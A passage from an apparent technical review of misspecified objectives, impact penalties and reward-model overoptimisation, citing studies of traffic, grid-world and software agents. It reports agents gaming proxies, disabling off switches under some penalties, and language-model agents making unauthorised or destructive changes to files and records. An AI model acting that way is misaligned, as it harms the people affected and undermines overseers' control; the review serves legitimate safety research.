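The other remedy is to **update the proxy over time**. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the controller off. Each proxy should use the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. At (3, 3, 6, 6), revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 1/6, and diversity and well-being 1/12, so the original proxy is a good starting choice. If the controller raises the scored pair together and lowers the unscored pair together, true utility climbs to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities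 are equal. This is the best possible outcome, and the person can secure it with an incomplete proxy by switching the controller off there. If the controller keeps going, true utility declines, and it drops below its starting value of 18 once the scored attributes pass about 6.7 each.

This works only if the controller is efficient, meaning it doesn't change any attribute more than its proxy score requires. An inefficient controller might destroy much of the diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react, so the only safe course would be to switch it off at once. The controller must also change the world slowly enough for people to check on it often along the way, and it must not resist correction.

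The paper also combines the remedies. In each round, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the controller holds the others constant. Starting from (3, 3, 6, 6), the controller could first trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5.24, then trade well-being for engagement until both are at 4.74. True utility is 19.97 after these two rounds and converges to 20 with more.

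Neth objects that somebody who can measure every attribute and its sensitivity hardly needs a proxy. He suggests that people instead stop optimising as soon as things seem to be getting worse, then look for a better proxy. For this they only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, because harm may appear late or have causes unrelated to the controller.

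A floor makes updating harder in a way that the single-person model doesn't show. Suppose people notice the decline when the recommender is at (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) and add diversity to the users' preference model. If they also reset the baseline to the present state, the loss of diversity becomes part of the new status quo. If they keep the original baseline, the floor can require the controller to restore some of the lost diversity. The designer therefore needs a record of the initial state, including attributes that nobody was scoring then.

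### When an omitted attribute is safe by accident

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the controller can lower an omitted attribute without affecting the included ones. This assumption fails if the attributes are physically linked. Suppose community well-being is always twice engagement quality, as it is at the start. The users' floor of 3 then guarantees well-being of at least 6, although no preference model includes it. The Nash bargain now leads to about (5.5, 3.7, 0, 7.5), so well-being ends higher than it began. Diversity has no such link and still falls to 0, which brings true utility down to 16.7.

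Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, describe unscored qualities as free-riding on scored ones when the same effort improves both. For instance, effort on reasoning may make an AI system's answers both more accurate and more coherent, even if the evaluation covers only accuracy. They conclude that such links reduce the neglect of unscored qualities but don't end it, as long as some of those qualities are imperfectly tied to the scored ones.

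A statistical correlation gives weaker protection than a physical link. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model optimisation as selecting only cases whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and raising that threshold. Suppose the scored and unscored parts of true utility are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation ρ. The paper's formula implies that, at high thresholds, each extra point of score comes with about 1 + ρ points of true utility. With ρ = 0.5, true utility rises by about 1.5 points, 0.5 of them from the unscored part, and with ρ = −0.25 it still rises by about 0.75.

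These results are much more hopeful than Theorem 1, but they assume that the correlation in ordinary cases persists in extreme ones. It can't persist in the recommender, because once the system has used all its resources, it can only increase revenue by reducing something else. Extreme cases can also behave differently for purely statistical reasons. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how often very large gaps between the score and the goal occur. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, where large gaps are fairly common and tend to come with low true value, selecting for higher scores drives the true goal towards its minimum.

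### Mentioning every attribute

Listing everything that matters in the objective avoids the omissions in Theorem 1, but the outcome can still be bad if the objective trades attributes off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people value but may have this flaw. It shows that if the set of possible states is bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome worth no more than a given level exactly when some Pareto-optimal state is worth no more than that level.

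In the recommender, every state that uses up the resources is Pareto-optimal, including (10, 0, 0, 0), which is worth only 10. So a proxy can reward all four attributes and still lead to a state with nothing but revenue. That is worse than the 14.1 from a proxy that omits two attributes but weighs the other two correctly. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant whose AI manager cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

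They point out that their theorem proves only that such proxies exist, and doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. Theorem 1 of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* is stronger in this respect because it applies to every proxy that omits an attribute.

But a small mistake can be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which the proxy is right everywhere except at a stepping stone to the real goal. The stepping stone has no value in itself, but the proxy gives it a reward equal to a twentieth of the goal's value. After reaching the goal, the controller has to spend a very long time in ordinary states, so it gets a higher average proxy score by staying on the stepping stone permanently.

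A floor is more useful against wrong trade-offs than against omissions, provided that different stakeholders score different attributes. Neth compares attributes to parties in a bargain, where nobody represents the unmentioned ones. If four stakeholders each score one of the recommender's attributes, with a floor at its starting level, no mistake about the relative importance of revenue and well-being can push either below the status quo. The Nash bargain then leads to about (3.4, 3.4, 6.2, 6.2), worth 19.2. But if one stakeholder's model covers all four attributes with the wrong weights, the floor applies only to the total, and the controller can still sacrifice any one attribute.

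### Optimising less

Because their theorem concerns full optimisation, Cross and colleagues suggest designs that limit it, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of actions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) provide some theoretical support for this approach in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They first ask how much information a designer must supply to make an objective safe for an extremely capable controller. The designer in effect has to list enough safe outcomes to include one the controller can bring about, because any single outcome may turn out to be unattainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries.

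This estimate assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. People's preferences are more regular than that. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, but they expect the list to stay very long because outcomes in the same group tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

Their other main result, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some level of optimisation will on average improve on the situation before the AI was deployed, however little information the designer can supply. In the recommender, true utility likewise rises to 20 before it falls. But the law doesn't specify which level is right, and it applies to a controller that departs only a little from a default way of acting. The random satisficer in the recommender considers every state that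 meets its target, however far from the status quo, and on average it does worse than doing nothing.

Theorem 1 also assumes that the controller optimizes only its proxy. Wang and Huang relax this assumption by adapting a classic economic model of employees who neglect the tasks their employer doesn't measure. In their version, an AI system responds partly to its evaluation, with weight λ, and partly to the true objective, with weight 1 − λ. They prove that unscored qualities still never get more effort than they should and may get less, but they need not fall to their minimum.

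The recommender fits the paper's model if each attribute is the square root of the effort spent on it and total effort is 100. Suppose the evaluation covers only revenue and engagement and weighs them correctly. With λ = 0.5, the system settles at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2). This is worth 19, compared with 18 for the status quo, even though the system neglects diversity and well-being. True utility falls below 18 only when λ exceeds about 0.65. A controller whose objective partly reflects what people want may therefore do good with an incomplete score, even when a controller that optimised only that score would do harm.

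Wang and Huang expect omissions to multiply as AI systems gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair does, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to evaluate and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A team that can evaluate five qualities per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. These counts treat every interaction as a separate quality and don't measure how much each one matters, so a drop in coverage need not mean an equally large loss. Still, a list of attributes that was nearly complete for a simple controller may omit most of what a more capable one can affect.

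## Experiments on side effects that no score mentions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes a controller that maximises its score. Trained agents stop short of that, so we need experiments to measure how much damage they do. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed proxies and observed the effects as the agents became more capable. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their four simulated environments were road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid.

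The proxies contain three types of error. A misweighted proxy covers the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong. A proxy with the wrong ontology uses the wrong quantity to capture a concept, such as using average speed to measure congestion. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right quantity in only part of the world.

| Error | Proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
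|---|---|---|
| Weight | Traffic: acceleration penalised too little | No |
| Weight | Traffic: lane changes penalised too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Weight | COVID: health counted too little | No |
| Weight | Riverraid: smooth movement counted too little | No |
| Ontology | Traffic: average speed replaces commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Ontology | COVID: political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
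| Ontology | Riverraid: penalty for shooting added | No |
| Ontology | Insulin: medical risk replaces the patient's costs | Yes, gradually |
| Scope | Traffic: speed measured only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |

Longer training, like a larger network, made agents more capable. It also lowered true reward in Riverraid, after a period in which the proxy and the true reward rose together.

Pan and colleagues call the sudden drops phase transitions. In one, the agent controls a car joining a highway, and its proxy is average speed. Agents with small networks merge, which slows the traffic slightly, but agents with larger networks stop on the ramp for good. Stopping raises average speed because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumber the stopped one, but it makes the average commute much longer. Tests on the smaller networks would have given little warning of this. The proxies were not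 obviously bad either, since most correlated positively with the true reward even in fully trained agents.

Wrong scope is the closest match to an omitted party. In the paper's example, a city can't afford to monitor speeds on every road, so it monitors only highways. A controller can then improve the measured speeds by pushing congestion onto local streets. The city knows that drivers dislike traffic jams, but it doesn't measure the jams on those streets. If the highway drivers were represented and had a floor, that floor would hold while the local streets filled up. The car on the ramp is different, because a floor on its own passengers' commuting time would have protected it. The evidence on scope is limited to one proxy in one traffic simulation.

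Pan and colleagues also tried to spot harmful agents without access to the true reward, by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They measured how often a detector rated a harmful agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing would score 50%. On the scope proxy, two detectors scored about 75% and a third scored 57%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five proxies tested.

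### Penalties for lost options

Impact penalties are meant to protect things that nobody has scored. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it, because the detour reduces its task reward only slightly, but will still break eggs if its task is to make an omelette.

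An obvious choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But this gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since there is no way back in either case. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all possible states s:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

R(x; y) is 1 if the agent is at y, decreases with the number of steps it needs to get there from x, and is 0 if it can never reach y. The undiscounted version ignores the number of steps. Suppose a room has two vases, each either whole or broken, and the agent can otherwise move freely. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts three quarters out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. In a room with more vases, breaking the third would add only 0.125 and the tenth less than 0.001, so the protection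 weakens quickly as more vases break.

The method needs no list of attributes or parties, but it does require a record of which states the agent can reach from which others, so the exact version is impractical outside small grid worlds. It also treats all states as equally worth keeping. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights for the states from human feedback, which would bring back a preference model and its omissions.

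### How the baseline causes interference and offsetting

Two grid worlds from the same paper show how a badly chosen baseline can make a penalty harmful. In one, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the plate. If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, the penalty counts eating the sushi as an irreversible change, so the agent takes the plate off the belt. Researchers call it **interference** when an agent prevents a change that would otherwise have happened.

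In the other world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The baseline is now what would have happened if the agent had never acted, in which case the vase breaks. After saving the vase, the agent is penalised at every step for departing from this baseline. It therefore collects its 50 points and puts the vase back on the belt. This fault, in which the agent undoes a benefit to return to the baseline, is called **offsetting**.

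The results for relative reachability, in the version where the number of steps matters, were:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Agent takes the food away | Vase stays safe |
| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | Person eats | Agent puts the vase back |
| What would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action | Person eats | Vase stays safe |

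Offsetting occurred even though this penalty counts only lost options, because saving the vase makes states with a broken vase slower to reach, and the formula values those states as much as any others. A status-quo floor uses the baseline in the middle row, but it doesn't encourage offsetting if its preference models are right, because nobody loses when the vase survives. The divergence penalty in the Open Agency Architecture also measures change from a world without the AI's actions, and it is vulnerable to offsetting. A floor measured from today's conditions has the other fault, because the controller then has to prevent declines that would have happened anyway.

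The baseline in the last row, called stepwise inaction, avoids both faults because the agent is penalised for each change only once. After the rescue, the intact vase is part of the baseline. To catch delayed harm, such as placing a vase on the belt, the method also has to simulate what follows from each action. But an agent that has already broken something has no reason to repair it, because the damage becomes part of the baseline too. Doing nothing can also be a dangerous default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where a driver who does nothing will crash, so spilling coffee in the car counts as no change compared with the baseline.

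They also tested whether agents would disable an off switch that could stop them before they reached their goal. When the baseline was a world where the agent never acted, penalties that counted only losses of options allowed the agent to disable the switch. Penalties that also counted gains prevented this but discouraged desirable changes. A floor counts only losses, so it also allows a controller to gain power as long as no stakeholder has a measured loss.

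### Attainable utility in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, took a related penalty to a much larger world. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) discourages actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i after taking action a, Q_i(s, ∅) is how well it could do after doing nothing for one step, and n is the number of auxiliary goals. Comparing an action with doing nothing for one step uses a stepwise baseline.

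The test environment, SafeLife, is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating grey cells or removing red ones. Its task reward ignores the green cells, which form fragile patterns that it can wreck just by walking past. The side-effect score is the distance between the final arrangement of green cells and the one that would have developed without the agent. The researchers compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

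| Task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create grey cells, more green cells present | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP needs no list of what to protect. Its single auxiliary goal came from a neural network trained to compress views of the game into one number, with no instructions about green cells. Turner and colleagues suspect that wrecking patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so that almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. They could not explain why four or eight goals worked less well than one.

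A cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from its starting state, protected green cells better than AUP in the middle two tasks. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent trained with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

The experiments measured protection only for green cells, and the penalty depends on the agent's own ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues note that effects far from the agent may not change that ability. In the river valley, draining the river might ruin a fishery across the border while changing little about what the controller can do with its pumps.

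The penalty weight, λ, is also hard to set. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP by adjusting the weight while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This solves the problem of choosing λ, but someone still has to define what counts as a violation.

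### Reading preferences from the state of the world

All these penalties treat good and bad changes alike, or at least don't distinguish the losses that matter to people. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) used the state of the environment when the agent arrives as evidence of what people want, since people have already been living in it. If a vase is still whole in the middle of a busy room, somebody has probably been walking around it.

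Their algorithm describes each state s by features f(s), such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting to increase θ · f(s). The weights θ are unknown. For any θ, the algorithm can work out how likely Alice was to leave the world in its present state s_0, by adding up the probabilities of all the histories τ that end there:

p(s_0 | θ) = Σ_τ p(τ | θ).

It picks the weights that make s_0 most likely, starting from a mild assumption that they are small. It then adds them to the weights in the agent's instructions, with a factor λ to balance the two.

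In small grid worlds, inferring preferences worked in several cases where penalties failed. In one room, a toy train ran around a track. An agent penalised for any deviation from the starting state immediately broke the train to keep it in place, which was a clear case of interference. Krakovna and colleagues expected Shah's method to interfere too, because it starts from the same state, but it didn't because it gave no weight to the train's position. In another room, the train needed a new battery, which the instructions didn't mention. Relative reachability and the deviation penalty both penalised using up a battery, so the train stopped. The agent with inferred preferences replaced the battery.

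This method needs a list of attributes, because the designer writes the features by hand. The designer doesn't have to specify how much each one matters, or even whether people like or dislike it. But the method learns only about things that people could have changed. When a vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, its survival was no evidence that she valued it, and the agent walked straight through it. When the agent was unsure where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because she might have had a chance to break it.

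Shah and colleagues give a more serious example. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the method wouldn't infer that they want it. The same applies to the valley's aquifer if the farms never had pumps powerful enough to drain it. And a party with no power over the valley, such as the country downstream, leaves little trace of its wishes there.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extends the approach to simulated robots by working backwards from the observed state, and achieves fairly good performance from a small number of states. It also describes a limit that more computing power won't remove. If Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, the mess doesn't show how tidy he would like it to be.

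### Protecting what others can still achieve

Relative reachability and AUP both protect the agent's own future abilities. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replaced these with the prospects of others. When the agent finishes in state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus a share of what others can expect from there:

α_1 · r_1(s, a, s′) + γ · α_2 · Σ_V P(V) · V(s′).

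Each V is a possible value function, which gives the total reward somebody could expect from a state, and P(V) is its probability. The coefficients α_1 and α_2 weight the agent's own reward and everyone else's, respectively, and γ discounts future reward.

In one experiment, two agents had to build a box in a factory that had only one key, and they lost a point for each step. Because the agents acted at the same time, the researchers used the other agent's expected rewards at each step instead of V. With no weight on the other agent's rewards, the learning agent left with the key. It scored −24 and the other agent scored −123, for a total of −147. Returning the key would lower the learner's score by 1 point and raise the other agent's by 90, so any weight above 1/90 led the learner to return it, which improved the total to −58.

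In a second example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points if anyone walks through. The acting agent walks through if it gives the owner a weight of 0 and goes around if the weight is 1. If the weight is 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too. A floor for the third agent would have ruled out the fence.

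A variant of the formula replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s_0), so the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but gains nothing for helping them. This is close to a floor, but the agent can still leave others worse off if its own gain is large enough.

The designer needs a set of value functions that includes interests like those of the affected parties, but doesn't have to name or count the parties. A party whose interests are unlike any in the set is as unprotected as the garden's owner with a weight of 0. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had no method for obtaining a realistic set. They also had to add up rewards that different agents may measure on very different scales, a problem that Nash's product avoids.

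### Side effects in software agents

The agents in these experiments acted in toy worlds. Language models now work with real files, email and customer records, and several groups have measured what they change without being asked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It listed the changes the user had authorised for each task, and a program counted any other change as collateral damage, regardless of how harmful it was.

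The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. About half of those runs affected somebody outside the workspace. The rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and a model's ability to finish tasks did not reliably predict its rate. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the user's goal about 88% of the time, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

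Much of the trouble came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when she had sent two with that subject. Models acted without asking in 38.8% of these cases, despite instructions to ask. Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, but that figure counts every ambiguous task as a success because those tasks had no goal to check. On the clear tasks alone it was 4.1%, which is a better estimate of how often a model does the job properly but damages something else. The rate was about twice as high when records depended on one another or were spread across several tools as when they stood alone or had outside recipients.

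Listing what the agent may change, instead of what it must protect, is a practical way to follow Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to hold unmentioned attributes constant. It works here because the tools record every change, so nobody has to think of the attributes in advance. Changes to an aquifer go unrecorded unless someone measures them, and even an office system doesn't record how an email affects the person who receives it.

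*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested for more destructive side effects, such as deleted files and weakened access controls. In one task, the user asks for a script that appends one file to another without adding the same content again if it runs twice. An agent met the request by emptying the second file, which nobody had asked it to touch. Four models completed an average of 95.1% of the 150 tasks. They succeeded but also caused the harm being tested for in 58.2% of all tasks, and succeeded without causing it in only 37.0%.

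Chen and colleagues kept rewording tasks until a weaker model both succeeded and caused harm, and built the benchmark from those cases, so the results don't estimate how often such agents do damage in ordinary use. People who checked a sample of 25 cases judged 84% to be valid tests. Stronger models often caused harm on the same tasks, but greater capability didn't consistently make outcomes worse, the way it had with several of the proxies in the traffic and COVID simulations. Claude Opus 5 both succeeded and caused harm in 56.2% of tasks, compared with 72.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

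Agents can damage other people's work as well as files. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) had language-model agents pursue separate tasks in shared code that an absent team also relied on. The agents' rewards took no account of that team. In tasks designed as traps, 43.7% of the changes that one agent made to help another harmed the absent team, although a safe way to help always existed. The two agents could have struck a bargain that satisfied both of them without any of that damage, so protecting the absent team in these cases required someone to check for the harm but didn't require sacrificing the goal.

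According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied side effects in language-model agents through evaluations, whereas older work built penalties into training. *RLVP* (2026) returns to penalties. In its system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes broke rules that didn't affect the outcome, such as a requirement to read a record before changing it, in nearly every episode. When training also penalised violations, almost all episodes were free of them and success stayed high. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the penalty cut a small model's harmful actions about sixfold. The model also took roughly three times as many productive actions, so the reduction in harm didn't come from inaction. But it rarely solved those tasks with or without the penalty, so the results don't show how the penalty would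 affect a more capable agent's success on them. The method also needs written rules, so it offers no direct protection against a harm that breaks none of them.

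## Learned reward models and a floor measured with error

A floor doesn't block side effects that no preference model scores, and it can also fail on things the models do score. In the river valley, the city's model gave plan B a gain of 4 when the true figure was −1, and the controller carried out the plan because of that mistake. Learned reward models always contain some error, so they are especially vulnerable to Goodhart pressure.

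### From comparisons to a score

Engineers usually fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of options. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the standard method, which assumes that a person chooses option a over option b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(u(b) − u(a))),

where u is the person's utility. This is the Bradley-Terry model. If the options are equally good, the choice is a coin toss. If a is 1 point better, people choose it about 73% of the time, and if it is 3 points better, about 95%. A program then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. If a neural network produces the scores, it can also score options that nobody has compared.

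Comparisons don't determine the zero point, since adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. This doesn't affect a floor, which uses only the difference between a plan's score and the status quo's.

Developers then optimise another system, such as a language model, against the reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers change the system itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Fitting a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

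Both methods select errors along with quality. Suppose each score is the true value X plus an independent error Z with mean 0. The options with the highest scores are then partly good and partly lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for normally distributed values and errors. If an option's score is x, its expected true value is

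E[X] + (x − E[X]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the true values and the errors vary equally, half of any apparent advantage over the average is error. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that management researchers call this the optimizer's curse.

A model can be accurate on average and still overestimate the benefit of the option it ranks best. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate and calibrated, the data come from a randomised trial, and the analysts keep separate data for checking. The treatment that looks best under the model has a predicted benefit of at least half the maximum possible, but its real benefit is zero.

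### The gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues measured how the damage grows with optimisation. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

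They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised system and the original one. KL divergence is a measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so even choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives only about 10 units, called nats. The gold score followed these curves, where α and β are constants fitted to the data:

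- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both cases the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. In the best-of-n formula, the gain in gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

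Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which postpones the decline and raises the peak. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. Systems with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same distance. In several of Pan and colleagues' environments, by contrast, agents did more damage as they became more capable. Gao and colleagues caution that none of their systems could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

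Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because they would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to proxies that fail on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They calculate that collecting new comparisons and refitting the proxy along the way would reduce this damage, but not the loss from random noise.

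Later work found overoptimisation in other methods too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve used for reinforcement learning to methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes overoptimisation as persistent across RLHF, these direct methods and choosing among finished answers.

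### How far the data allow a search to go

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the greatest achievable true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The logarithm comes from a selection problem. If you compare every pair of options, M comparisons can rank about √(2M) options, or about 775 when M is 300,000. The best of m normally distributed values lies only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, so ranking many more options improves the best one very little.

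Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score when the labels were exact, and about 95% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slowness. If the gain is proportional to √log M, 500 times as much data raises it by only about 40%.

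The law also suggests stopping at a K that grows in step with log M, because a tighter limit wastes information and a looser one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n, n can therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. But the law describes the average gain from a single reward model, whereas a floor depends on every party's score being right for the one plan that the controller picks.

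### A plan that measures exactly at the floor

The following calculation, which is not from any of these papers, applies the formula for independent normal errors to a floor. Suppose plans attractive to party A tend to hurt party B. Among these plans, B's true change from the status quo has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so about 16% leave B no worse off. The model of B's preferences adds an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

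If B's model gives a plan the reading m, B's expected true change is

−1 + (m + 1)/2.

A plan that measures exactly at the floor (m = 0) has a true value 0.5 below it on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the probability that the plan is below the floor is about 76%. B's reading must be +1 for the expected change to be zero, and about +3.3 for the risk of falling below the floor to drop to 5%. Only about one plan in 900 reaches +3.3, and requiring it would reject more than 99% of the plans that wouldn't have hurt B.

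A better model reduces the harm more than it reduces the risk. If the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.5, a plan that the model places at the floor is on average only 0.2 below it, but the probability that it is below is still 67%. The main benefit is a much smaller margin. A reading about 1.2 above the floor is now enough to limit the risk to 5%, and 2.6% of plans reach it.

The errors are concentrated at the floor because of how the controller chooses plans. Suppose it maximises A's gain, subject to B's floor. The plans that are best for A usually hurt B, so the controller gives up A's gain only until B's reading just reaches the floor, which is then said to bind. Most plans that good for A do hurt B, and those that pass tend to be the ones whose errors make them look better for B than they are. In the example, 55% of all plans that pass leave B worse off, compared with 76% of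 those exactly at the floor.

The problem gets worse as the search finds plans that are even better for A, whose interests oppose B's. Suppose these plans change B's position by −2 on average. A reading of 0 then means an expected loss of 1 and a 92% chance of harm, although B's model is as accurate as before.

The Nash product makes the controller less likely to leave B exactly at the floor, because a gain of zero for B makes the product zero. But it also multiplies A's gain by B's measured gain, so an inflated measurement that helps a plan clear the floor also makes it more likely to be chosen over other plans.

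### Margins and ensembles

A safety margin lowers each score by some multiple of its uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to best-of-n sampling by selecting the answer with the highest value of

r̂ − λα,

where r̂ is the reward model's score, α is an estimate of its uncertainty about that answer, and λ sets the degree of caution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives almost the same formula. The method works if the uncertainty estimate is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. With a floor, this has a side effect. The status quo is usually the most familiar option, so the deduction falls almost entirely on new plans, and a cautious controller may end up doing nothing.

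One way to estimate uncertainty is to fit several reward models, called an ensemble, and see where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The average offers limited protection, because one model that greatly overestimates a plan can raise its average enough for it to be chosen. The lowest score protects against overestimating a plan as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate it.

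*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one formula, −β log E[e^(−r/β)], where the average E runs over the models' scores r. A large β gives roughly the ordinary average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. Suppose three models of the city's preferences score plan B at 4, 3 and −1. The plan passes easily if judged by the average, 2, but fails if judged by the lowest score, −1. With β = 1 the formula gives about 0.07, and the plan barely passes. Whether the floor protects the city therefore depends on the designer's choice of β, which the data don't determine.

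An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Afrin and Shihab show that J equally accurate models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth only

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ρ = 0.5, ten models are worth fewer than two, and no number of models is worth more than two. If every model of the city's water needs comes from wet-year data, all of them may underestimate the harm of plan B, and the lowest score will too.

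Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the models' scores alone, because the scores would be the same if the plan were really better and the models had no such error. Agreement among the models is therefore weak evidence that a plan is safe. Afrin and Shihab's bound on the loss from a shared error grows with the number of options searched. Detecting the error takes an outside check, such as measuring the reservoir. Noise in that check looks exactly like an error that all the models share, so Afrin and Shihab recommend two checks that work by different means, so that their errors are unlikely to coincide.

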